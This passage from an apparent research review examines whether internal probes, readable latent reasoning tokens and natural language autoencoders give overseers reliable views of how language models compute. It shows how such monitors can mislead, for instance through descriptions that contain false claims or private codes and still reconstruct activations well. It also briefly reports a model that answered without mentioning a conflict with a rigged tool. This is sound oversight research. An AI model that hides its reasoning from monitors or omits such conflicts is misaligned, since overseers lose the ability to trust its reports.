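*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) is the most careful attempt to separate these explanations. Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs every token through the same 48 layers four times, and trained probes on activations from all four passes.

In an early test on GSM8k, measures of an answer's length predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.687, better than the model's confidence at 0.569. Together, length and confidence reached 0.731, and adding activations raised this to 0.797. But length was misleading here, because the model was allowed only 224 tokens per answer and many of the long answers marked wrong had been cut off. When Kirin reran the procedure on 600 other problems, 61% of answers counted as correct at that limit. With 448 tokens, 94% of the answers that reached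 a conclusion were correct.

In the main experiment, Kirin removed length as a factor by letting the probe see only the first 48 tokens of reasoning. The questions are logic puzzles that give a few facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers to each question and left out any that had already stated a conclusion within those 48 tokens. On the first 599 questions, the probe reached 0.758, while confidence over the same tokens was nearly useless at 0.515. From these results alone, a developer would conclude that the activations hold a great deal of information that the output doesn't.

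Difficulty explains much of that gap. Prompt length and the number of rules needed for the proof together scored 0.686, without any information from the model. Kirin then generated 1,164 new questions and fixed the analysis in advance. The baseline combined confidence with six facts about each question, including which option was correct. It scored 0.681, and the probe scored 0.683. Using both gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so the true gain could be zero.

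Comparing two answers to the same question controls for difficulty. In 73 pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. So the probe detects something about the individual attempt. But a simple classifier that used only which words occurred in the same 48 tokens did just as well, at 75%. In a later check, the probe succeeded mainly in pairs where the wrong answer went on to reach its conclusion first (76%, against 52% in the other pairs). The probe may largely be detecting attempts that will conclude early, which a reader could also detect from the text.

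Kirin repeated the comparison on GSM8k, where the probe picked the right answer in 53% of 253 pairs, which is indistinguishable from guessing. This is discouraging for using such a score to rank several attempts at the same maths problem.

### How much the model's own output already contains

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) made the visible answer as uninformative as they could. They gave models a set of premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed, to be answered with one word, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. They tested each probe only on logical structures absent from its training data.

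The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES every time, so it was right exactly when the conclusion was valid. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Much of this knowledge was already visible in the scores that the model gives to the words YES and NO before choosing between them. The difference between these scores, the margin, reached an AUROC of 0.887. It favoured YES on every question, but by more when YES was right. Villuri and colleagues moved the cut-off between the two answers by a single fitted number, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

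| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Gain from the probe (before rounding) | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The gain was larger on a second task, tracking an ant's moves on a grid. On short paths, the 0.6B model's margin scored 0.587 and the probe scored 0.704. Probes may therefore help most when a small model has computed part of an answer but can't yet output it.

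Villuri and colleagues also tested the more usual arrangement, in which the model writes its own conclusion. Ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness, matched or beat the probes. On the 4B model's answers, with careful labels, the visible features scored 0.947 and the probe scored 0.818. The visible features did well because these models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to see. Before the answer had begun, four measures of difficulty beat every probe they tried.

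Studies on other tasks have found similarly small gains:

- Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard maths problems. The probe reached 0.81, and eleven features of the written reasoning reached 0.78 and 0.77. They had decided beforehand that only a lead of 0.05 would count.
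- On code, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) puts a probe level with the best confidence measure in one model (0.842 against 0.838) and slightly behind it in another (0.677 against 0.703).
- In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations added about 3 percentage points of accuracy at most once the baseline included a rough category of difficulty. On the obscure questions they made the prediction slightly worse.

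The last of these studies also suggests why the gains should be small. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as the model, and when a model represents a false claim as true, its internals may contain no sign of the error.

### Features that predict errors without causing them

Zhao and colleagues' two repairs might suggest that the features that predict errors also cause them. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested this much more broadly in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, using sparse autoencoders on two Gemma 3 models and eight multiple-choice datasets. Features at the end of the prompt predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.715.

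Many features predict errors for irrelevant reasons. One might be active whenever the correct option is labeled A, and another whenever the prompt uses a certain layout. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore presented each question with several layouts and option orders, and screened out features that depended heavily on layout, option order, or the question's topic or wording. From the remaining features, they picked 55 that looked likely to influence the answer. They then switched each one off, set it to its average or strengthened it, and recorded whether the answer changed.

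Editing features rarely changed the answer. Edits to the selected features in the text of the question and the options made 0.189% of the wrong answers right, compared with 0.058% for randomly chosen features. The selected features influenced the answer more than random ones, but did not reliably push it toward right or wrong. In about 41,000 edits, 35 wrong answers became right and 36 right answers became wrong.

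They also ran an adapted version of HalluSAE, an earlier method for finding features linked to false answers. Its features predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.775, but random sets of features did nearly as well at 0.761. The signal is evidently spread over so many features that almost any large sample contains it. Of the features HalluSAE relied on, 95.5% failed the screen, but the screen is strict. It rejects any feature that ranks in the top fifth on any of four tests, so if the four rankings were unrelated, 59% of all features would fail in a given setting.

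The audit doesn't contradict the two repairs, because the methods differed. Zhao and colleagues chose a feature by hand for one error, after reading what the feature represented. Nourbakhsh and colleagues applied the same few edits to whichever questions activated a feature most. But the audit does mean that a feature's ability to predict errors is a poor reason to expect that changing the feature will fix them.

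### How much of the prediction is legibility?

Difficulty, confidence and the visible text seem to be enough to get most of the improvement over chance that internal measurements give. In Kirin's second set of puzzles, confidence and facts about the question gave 77% of the combined score's improvement. Features of the written reasoning in Subhnil and colleagues' study gave about 90% of the probe's improvement, and Villuri and colleagues' margin gave 83% in the smallest model and 98% in the largest. A probe may reach the same score from different information, so these percentages don't show how much of its score depends on difficulty, confidence or the text.

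CRV is the main exception. The best confidence score got only 62% of the way to CRV's result on arithmetic and GSM8k, and 34% on Boolean expressions. A baseline trained on several confidence scores and the length and position of each step would probably close some of the gap, though I would expect a real difference to remain on arithmetic.

Any predictive power that remains after accounting for length and confidence is not necessarily due to legibility. Of the measurements covered so far, only verified traces score an answer by whether someone can follow its steps, and their AUROC of 0.81 is no higher than what ordinary probes and text features reach on other tasks. To attribute any of the remaining predictive power to legibility, a study would have to show that a verified trace still predicts correctness when problems have the same number of steps and the model is equally confident in its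 answers.

A readable trace may be more useful for finding an error, as in the problem about Bailey's savings, than for predicting one. By contrast, when Subhnil and colleagues used probes to find the step after which a solution could no longer be saved, no single probe did better than a rule that picked a late step based only on the solution's length.

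## Do readable steps show how the answer was computed?

The prompt edits in forward chaining show that the decoded numbers change with the question, but not that the answer depends on those numbers, because editing the prompt can also change the answer directly. Researchers have tried to test for this dependence by looking for readable numbers in models that lack the supposed mechanism, and by changing the latent tokens while keeping the question the same.

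### Readable numbers without latent reasoning

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues did both in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. They trained Coconut and CODI on GPT-2 Small and compared them with four control models:

- The pause model follows Coconut's staged training schedule, but it never feeds an activation back in. Learned vectors, the same for every problem, fill the latent positions. The model can still compute there, because attention brings in information from the question.
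- Mixed-stage Coconut keeps the feedback but disturbs the schedule. In 30% of training updates, it practises a stage other than the current one.
- The written-reasoning model learned from ordinary step-by-step solutions and had no latent training.
- The base model had no training on the task at all.

For the last two, the researchers inserted latent positions at test time so that there were activations to decode. They then projected the final-layer activation at each position onto the vocabulary and counted how often the decoded tokens matched an intermediate result in the reference solution. They repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

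| Model | Positions with a match, GPT-2 | Problems solved, GPT-2 | Positions with a match, Llama | Problems solved, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.4% | 1.4% | 30.7% | 7.7% |
| Written reasoning | 28.2% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 53.3% |
| Pause model | 62.1% | 26.4% | 58.2% | 26.8% |
| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 42.1% | 30.8% | 9.0% | 51.7% |
| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% | 30.2% | 44.6% |

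On GPT-2, the pause model's tokens match true intermediate results much more often than CODI's, but the pause model solves far fewer problems. Among the four models with latent positions, ranking by readability nearly reverses the ranking by accuracy on both GPT-2 and Llama, and the most readable GPT-2 model solves the fewest problems. Readability could still predict correctness within each model, as with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's four models. Suppose one model is readable on 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and another on 50% and 10%. Readability predicts correctness in both, but the second model could easily be more accurate.

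The averages are somewhat unfair to CODI because its match rate alternates between 70–75% at one position and under 1% at the next. The pause model's rate stays between 59% and 66% throughout, so CODI is more readable at its best positions. The count also seems to include tokens ranked below the top one, since some positions match two different results. In the sample projections, the pause model's top token was mostly the marker that comes before the answer, so its numbers were probably ranked lower. Even so, the comparison shows that a model can produce decodable arithmetic without feedback.

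Aswal and colleagues found the same problem with the claim that Coconut explores several paths at once on ProsQA. Coconut gave increasing probability to the categories that lead to the target, but the pause model did too, without any feedback.

### Removing and restoring latent tokens

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) states that if Coconut's latent tokens encode the reasoning, targeted changes to them should change the output. Most causal tests of Coconut are based on this prediction. Aswal and colleagues made the crudest change, skipping the latent tokens at test time so that each model had to answer immediately.

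| GPT-2 model | Arithmetic, with latent tokens | Arithmetic, without | Graph problems, with | Graph problems, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause model | 26.4% | 21.4% | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 30.8% | 39.1% | 96.0% | 91.8% |
| CODI | 41.8% | about 25% | about 80% | about 80% |

Coconut depends on its latent tokens for arithmetic but hardly at all for the graph problems in ProsQA, as in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests. The pause model has the most readable tokens but loses only 5 points without them, and mixed-stage Coconut does better without its own. On Llama, however, the pause model falls from 26.8% to 3.9% without its tokens. How much the answer depends on a latent token therefore varies with the task, the training and the base model, and can't be judged from how readable the token is.

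An unchanged score doesn't prove that the tokens were idle, because the model may fall back on another method when they are missing. Aswal and colleagues therefore also used causal tracing, which has three steps:

1. Run the model on a problem and save its activations.
2. Run it on a partner problem with a different answer.
3. Run the partner problem again, but overwrite the activations at chosen positions with the saved ones.

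If the chosen positions matter, the third run should behave like the first. The score is

$$\mathrm{IE} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $D$ measures how far the model's probabilities for the answer tokens are from those of the first run (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and "corrupted" refers to the second run. A score of 1 means that the overwriting fully restores the original behaviour, 0 means that it does nothing, and a negative score means that it makes things worse.

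For Coconut on arithmetic, the average divergence was 10.2 in the second run and 3.2 after restoring all the latent tokens, which gives a score of about 0.69. Restoring the whole prompt gives 0.52. So the latent tokens can largely override a conflicting question. On the graph problems, the scores are about 0.07 for the latent tokens and 0.90 for the prompt. CODI scores 0.48 for the latent tokens and 0.60 for the prompt on arithmetic, and Coconut on Llama scores only 0.20 for its latent tokens.

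In Coconut on GPT-2, an unreadable position seems to have about as much influence as the readable one next to it. The match rate alternates between roughly 20–30% and 65–73% from one position to the next, but the scores for restoring single tokens don't follow this pattern. They are all close to 0.4 for the first three latent tokens and then fall to 0.07 for the sixth.

Liang and Pan saw something similar on their polynomial problems. On two-step problems, the intermediate value could be decoded at all six of CODI's latent positions. When they corrupted an input that this value depends on, restoring the first latent token recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy and restoring the second about 70%, but restoring a later one recovered nothing. Another test, which blocked attention to all but one position, suggests that the third and fourth tokens can also supply the value. The readable copies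 at the fifth and sixth positions appear to be unused.

In their last causal test, Aswal and colleagues looked for the directions in each latent token to which the loss is most sensitive. On the graph problems, Coconut had only about 12 such directions out of 768. Removing them changed no answers, but multiplying them by 100 changed 34% of answers, compared with 1% for random directions. They conclude that influence is graded, and that asking whether a latent token is "used" or "not used" is the wrong question. The graph result only weakly supports this, because multiplying by 10 changed only 0.2% of answers, and multiplying by 100 probably takes the model far from any state it normally reaches. The arithmetic result is stronger evidence, because removing the sensitive directions cut Coconut's score from 35.7% to 9.2%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 34.6%.

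However, these tests show that the token matters without showing that the number someone reads from it does. Aswal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what their sensitive directions represent.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, take a more favourable view, describing latent tokens in Coconut-style models as "compressed, faithful representations of reasoning steps". They base this mainly on finding that a linear map can convert latent tokens into approximations of the activations behind written steps. Their own interventions give reason to doubt the conclusion. Removing every latent token changed 10.7% of answers. Replacing a problem's latent tokens with those from another problem changed 2.5% of answers, while doing the same with written reasoning changed 95%. Nudging an early latent token changed up to 24% of answers, but they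 chose the direction of the nudge to favour the correct answer. This shows that the model can be steered through its latent tokens, but gives little evidence about whether it normally gets its answer from the steps they resemble.

### Setting the latent tokens against the question

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) tested the decoded steps and the answer together. Its model, FLaRe, starts from random noise and refines eight vectors at once, instead of producing latent tokens one after another. The refined vectors form a "thought", from which the model answers. A separate decoder can turn the thought into written equations without seeing the question, but the model doesn't need these equations to answer.

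Their twin test changes one number in a problem. If Ann is 9 and her brother is twice her age, he will be 21 in three years. In the twin problem Ann is 8, so the answer is 19. The researchers run the model on the twin, save its thought, and insert it while the model answers the original question. If the model then answers 19 instead of 21, it followed the inserted thought.

Across 824 such pairs, a model that writes out its reasoning followed the inserted steps 97% of the time. FLaRe followed the inserted thought in 40% of pairs, CODI in 32% and Coconut in 7%. Many of the failures occurred because the twin's thought was wrong, so it couldn't lead to the twin's correct answer. In pairs where a model solves both problems on its own, the rates rise to 91% for FLaRe, 68% for CODI and 19% for Coconut. A second stage of training raised FLaRe's accuracy from 55% to 59% but lowered its rate on these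 pairs to 76%.

For pairs where the edit changes an intermediate value, Ouali and colleagues also checked whether the decoded steps contained the twin's values. They decoded FLaRe's thoughts with its own decoder and the other models' thoughts with vocabulary projection.

| Model | Decoded steps match the twin | Answer matches the twin | Both match |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 24.8% | 40.3% | 16.1% |
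| Coconut | 44.7% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| FLaRe, first stage | 81.0% | 44.1% | 40.5% |

Coconut's readable steps usually changed without the answer changing to match. CODI's answer often changed to match when the readable steps didn't, so projection must be missing much of what CODI uses. FLaRe comes closest to what an overseer would want, because when its answer matched the twin, its decoded steps also matched more than 90% of the time. But when its steps matched, its answer failed to match about half the time, mostly because the thought went wrong after the matching value.

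The Coconut result may not apply to every Coconut model, because Ouali and colleagues used Dilgren and Wiegreffe's Llama version, which was the least dependent on its latent tokens. The GPT-2 version, whose arithmetic collapses without them, might do considerably better.

### Why might readable steps and right answers go together?

At least four explanations fit the link that Dilgren and Wiegreffe found, and they make different predictions.

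| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The readable steps produce the answer | Changing a step inside the model changes the answer to match |
| Easy problems produce both | The link weakens among equally hard problems, and among several attempts at the same problem |
| Training on written solutions produces both | Readable steps appear in any model trained on such solutions, and disappear without that training |
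| Skipped steps cause errors | Putting the missing value back corrects the answer |

The twin test is the most direct test of whether the readable steps produce the answer, and it only partly supports the claim that they do. CODI's thoughts often determine its answer, but the part of them that is readable by projection matches the answer much less often.

Correct answers can also become less dependent on the required steps during training. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) edited 405 ProsQA problems so that the other of the two options became correct. Over ten epochs of training, Coconut's accuracy on the original problems rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, but the share of its correct answers that switched after the edit, as they should have, fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. They also trained Coconut on two versions of the same school maths problems. During training, its answers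 became more sensitive to noise in the latent tokens when it had to produce a number, but less sensitive when it only had to choose between two options. A choice of two may make shortcuts easier to find, so evidence that the steps matter in open-ended arithmetic may not apply to multiple-choice tests.

Problem difficulty probably explains part of the link between readability and correctness, because readability drops on longer problems. Comparing several attempts at the same problem would settle this, but Coconut and CODI produce only one latent sequence per question unless someone adds noise. FLaRe would suit this test better because it produces a different thought from each random start.

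There is good evidence that training on written solutions makes latent tokens readable. The pause model had this training but no feedback, and its tokens were readable. Ouali and colleagues inserted six pauses into a model trained only on answers. It still solved 30% of the problems, but all the intermediate results appeared in order for 3.8% of questions, compared with 38.5% for CODI. Liang and Pan found that the readable values remained when they dropped the loss term that pulls CODI's student towards its teacher, but disappeared when they also dropped the teacher's training on written steps. The base Llama model is an exception, with matches at 31% of positions despite no training on the task.

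But this explanation alone can't account for why a single model's steps are readable more often when its answer is right, since its right and wrong answers come from the same training. Something else must differ between the problems. Problems closer to the training examples may be both easier to solve and more likely to produce the familiar steps. If so, difficulty would account for the link with right answers, and training would explain only why the steps are readable at all.

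Dilgren and Wiegreffe favour skipped steps as the cause of errors, but Liang and Pan's results show that a missing step can be harmless. Their problems multiply a running value by each new input, add 1, and keep the remainder after division by 50. If an input is 25, the product leaves a remainder of 0 or 25, depending only on whether the running value was even or odd, so the model can do without most of the earlier history. In chains of four or more steps, CODI's latent tokens contained only the last one or two intermediate values, yet the model could still succeed. With a prime number such as 41 in place of 50, no input erases the history this way. Accuracy then fell sharply, and even the last intermediate value became unreadable. The difficulty explanation also predicts this result, since the harder task reduced both accuracy and readability.

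To show that a skipped step caused an error, a researcher would have to put the missing value back and see whether the answer became right. The two feature edits in CRV did something similar for written reasoning. Chang and colleagues' nudges come close to this test, but they push toward the correct answer rather than toward a particular missing step.

In arithmetic, readable steps probably go with correct answers partly because easier problems tend to produce both, and partly because the model makes some use of the readable values to compute its answer. The values are probably readable at all because the model was trained on written solutions. None of these experiments shows how much each factor contributes.

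### Can an unfaithful trace still be useful?

One reply is that a trace doesn't have to be faithful to predict correctness. If readable steps tend to accompany right answers, they can help a developer decide which answers to trust. Aswal and colleagues make the related point that written reasoning is often an inaccurate account of how a model reached its answer but still gives overseers something to monitor.

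After FLaRe's second stage of training, the steps decoded from the model's thoughts ended in the right answer on 62.6% of test problems, while the model's own answers were right on 59.1%, so its answers did not always follow the decoded steps. Some of the difference may come from the decoder, which is about three times the size of the model and can correct an imprecise thought. But the decoder doesn't see the question, so the thought must have supplied most of the solution.

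This reply holds only while readable steps and correct answers occur together, and a change in training can end that. On Llama, mixing the stages of Coconut's training schedule cut the share of readable positions from 73% to 9% and raised accuracy from 33% to 52%. Someone who had learned from the ordinary version to doubt answers with few readable steps would have doubted most of the better model's correct answers.

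## Can a readable description of a model's state be false?

Training can also improve the tool that reads a model's internals while leaving the model unchanged. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which produced the carrot-and-rabbit description, work this way. Their output is ordinary English, so it is about as easy to follow as a description of a model's internals can be, but much of it is false.

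### How the round trip works

In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a verbalizer describes one of a model's activations in text, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that both start as copies of the model being studied, which stays frozen. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few hundred tokens. The reconstructor trains on these descriptions, and its accuracy sets the verbalizer's reward.

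The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is an activation scaled to length 1, $\hat h$ is its reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the average squared error is 0.5 when guessing the average and 0.15 for the reconstructions, the FVE is 0.7.

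This formula doesn't measure whether the text is true, or even whether it is English. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave it a warm start. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to guess what a model reading each one would be "thinking about". The verbalizer learned to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the guesses. The warm start gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A KL penalty kept the verbalizer's wording close to that of its warm-started version. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up.

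### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested descriptions from different stages of training on five tasks, such as inferring a property of the text or predicting what the model would do. For three Claude models, scores rose along with FVE, though sometimes only slightly, as when the Opus 4.6 verbalizer went from 83% to 86% on classification. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tests can compare NLAs but can't show that an NLA reveals anything hidden.

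In one case study, Opus 4.6 received an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a rigged calculation tool that returned 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions of its internal state suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this, because a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem and had more influence on the answer than the tool's output did.

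The descriptions also contained made-up claims. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that wasn't in the text. Claims about themes were more reliable than specific ones. For Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one.

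### Why reconstruction doesn't require truth

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. Suppose a verbalizer writes "a recipe for soup" when, and only when, the text is about tax law. The reconstructor can learn this convention and rebuild the activation well, but the description misleads a human reader every time.

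*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on initialization that came close to producing such a verbalizer. The experimenters used Anthropic's released code to train two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, with 20,000 web documents instead of the usual 100,000. One had an ordinary warm start. For the other, they told Claude to identify the relevant features of each text and then write something related but false.

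| Warm start | FVE after training | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False guesses | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The experimenters ran both verbalizers on 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims and scored every claim from 0 to 1 against the text, with instructions to give partial credit generously and skip anything it couldn't check. The experimenters call a claim that fits the text "plausible" rather than "true" because a correct statement about the text might still be wrong about the model's computation. The second verbalizer's claims were 99.3% implausible, with almost no loss in reconstruction. Training also made the ordinary verbalizer's claims less plausible than they had been after its warm start.

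A few accurate words in a description may account for most of the reconstruction. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. The final paragraph of a description deals with that word, and the reconstructor relies mostly on that paragraph. An NLA that learned from only the final paragraphs of Claude's guesses reached an FVE of 0.67. Another NLA, which started out trying to quote the text's last 64 tokens, reached the same FVE even though its quotations were largely invented.

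Training removes some kinds of error. When the experimenters had Claude end every guess by demanding the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within the first 100 of 780 training steps. A sentence that is the same in every description gives the reconstructor no information about the activation, so training favors using the space for something else. But a false statement that varies with the activation can help reconstruction, and the same training will leave it in place.

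Qwen2.5-7B is a small and fairly old model, and the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate, even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61. FVE isn't strictly comparable between models, but someone who used it to choose between these NLAs would have picked the less accurate one.

### Descriptions that become more useful and less accurate

Lek and colleagues repeated the standard training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B. They measured the descriptions' usefulness by having another language model answer questions from the description alone, and their accuracy by having a judge check each claim against the source text. As FVE rose, the descriptions became more useful but contained more unsupported claims and more writing defects. The correlation between FVE and an index of these two faults was between 0.78 and 0.96.

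The same combination appeared in four NLAs that Anthropic had released. The source text contradicted or failed to support at least 76% of the descriptions' claims, yet a model given only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In one example, the source text states that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description refers to a man's "actual full name" but gives it as Kristopher Ellis, and then as Tracy Ellzell. A reader would correctly learn that the text reveals someone's real name but would get the name wrong.

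The studies disagree on the trend, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed flat. Differences between the models or the judges might explain the disagreement, but training didn't make the claims more accurate in any of the NLAs that were started in the ordinary way. The 76% probably overstates how often the descriptions are wrong about the model's state, because a model can represent something that isn't in the text, such as a rhyme it plans to use, though this explanation is less plausible for the invented names.

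Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true statement. For vectors of length 1, the squared error of a guess $u$ is $2 - 2\,h^\top u$, so the best possible average error after reading a description $z$ is

$$\min_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - u \rVert^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that could have led to that description. Lek and colleagues imagine four equally likely activations pointing up, down, left and right. A description that amounts to "left or right" rules out half of them, but left and right average to zero, just as all four do. The best error is 2 with or without the description, so the verbalizer gains nothing by giving this true information.

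Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. Most claims were still unsupported, but at similar usefulness the share was lower than under standard training: 61% instead of 78% on Gemma, 72% instead of 84% on Qwen, and 73% instead of 81% on Apertus.

### Can a verbalizer show the steps of a calculation?

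Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their steps. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. A verbalizer that could recover the unwritten steps would be valuable. Researchers tested whether released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B could do so. They gave each model about 900 competition maths problems, required an immediate answer, and verbalized the activation at the last position before the answer.

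Gemma solved only 15% of the problems and Llama 18%, so the researchers focused on the 123 easiest. Each model solved 45 of them. The verbalizer for Qwen2.5 was nearly useless. The table gives the other two models' results on these 123 problems.

| Content of the description | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer appears | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
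| The model's answer stands out from other candidates | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of steps | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

Here too, readable reasoning goes with correct answers. A hint of reasoning predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.81 for Gemma and about 0.7 for Llama. However, the graders, copies of Claude Opus 4.7, had information about which answers were wrong, and the researchers warn that this may have lowered the grades for those answers.

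The researchers also couldn't rule out that the verbalizers were making the reasoning up. If a verbalizer can recover the problem and the answer from an activation, it can invent steps that connect them, and this is easier when the answer is right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote fake descriptions given only the problem statements and some sample descriptions. The reconstructor did as well with the best of ten fakes as with the real description. A different kind of verbalizer, trained to answer questions about Qwen3-8B's activations, produced convincing solutions that reached the right answer just as often when Qwen3 itself had got the problem badly wrong.

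One problem asks how many cans of soup John can buy for $1.00 at 24 cents each. Gemma correctly answered 4. The description mentioned dividing a dollar by 25 cents and referred to candies, so the method looks right but the number and the objects are wrong. The tool may not be able to be much more precise than this. When only the price of a can varied, the average activation across the versions was a better guess than the reconstruction for all three NLAs, so the FVE measured against that average was below zero. Gemma's NLA had reached an FVE of 0.71 in training on varied text. Distinguishing topics such as soup and tax law contributes to a high FVE on such text, and an NLA can do that while missing the difference between 24 and 25.

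In another problem, Gemma had to find the smallest positive whole number $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of these. When the researchers rewrote the description to refer to powers of two and added the resulting change to the activation, Gemma answered 6. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the description had identified the mistake, because across 65 promising problems, edits written for each problem corrected 11 answers, and edits borrowed from a random other problem corrected 10. Almost any change to the activation may be enough to correct some wrong answers.

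### Wrong features that reconstruct better

Reconstruction can also be misleading for sparse autoencoders, even though they don't produce sentences that could be false. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 50 known features, about 11 of which were active at a time. They trained autoencoders with different limits on the average number of active features, a setting called L0. With L0 at 11, the autoencoder learned the true features exactly. With L0 at 5, it learned mixtures of features, yet its mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 for the dictionary of true features held to the same limit.

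A smaller example shows why. Suppose a "France" feature and a "Paris" feature are perpendicular directions of length 1. Both appear in 80% of texts, and each appears alone in 10%. The autoencoder can use only one direction at a time. A dictionary with the two true features misses one of them whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.8. Now replace "Paris" with a blend halfway between the two. The new dictionary reconstructs the joint case and "France" alone perfectly. "Paris" alone has an error of 0.5, so the average error is 0.05. The wrong dictionary therefore has a much lower error than the true one, and a person who read the blend as "Paris" would often be mistaken.

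Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local optimum, so training moves away from it. Researchers commonly compare autoencoders by how well they reconstruct at a given sparsity, which at these settings would lead them to reject a perfect autoencoder. The true features of a real language model are unknown, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw similar signs of mixing in Gemma 2 2B and conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0.

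### What to check a legibility score against

A verbalizer's score comes from a reconstructor trained alongside it, so a developer should also score it with one trained separately. Dingeto (2026) did this in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, using artificial texts whose true content is known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, which are false wording that the reconstruction depended on. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

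Rewording the descriptions is a weaker test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and FVE dropped only slightly. This counts against codes hidden in the phrasing or order. But a false statement keeps its meaning when it is reworded, so the kind of code that Dingeto found could pass this test.

A good overall score is also weak evidence for any single sentence. Dingeto audited 1,517 specific claims from Anthropic's released Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer by replacing each with a false alternative. Only about 2% of these replacements made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, since a related test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

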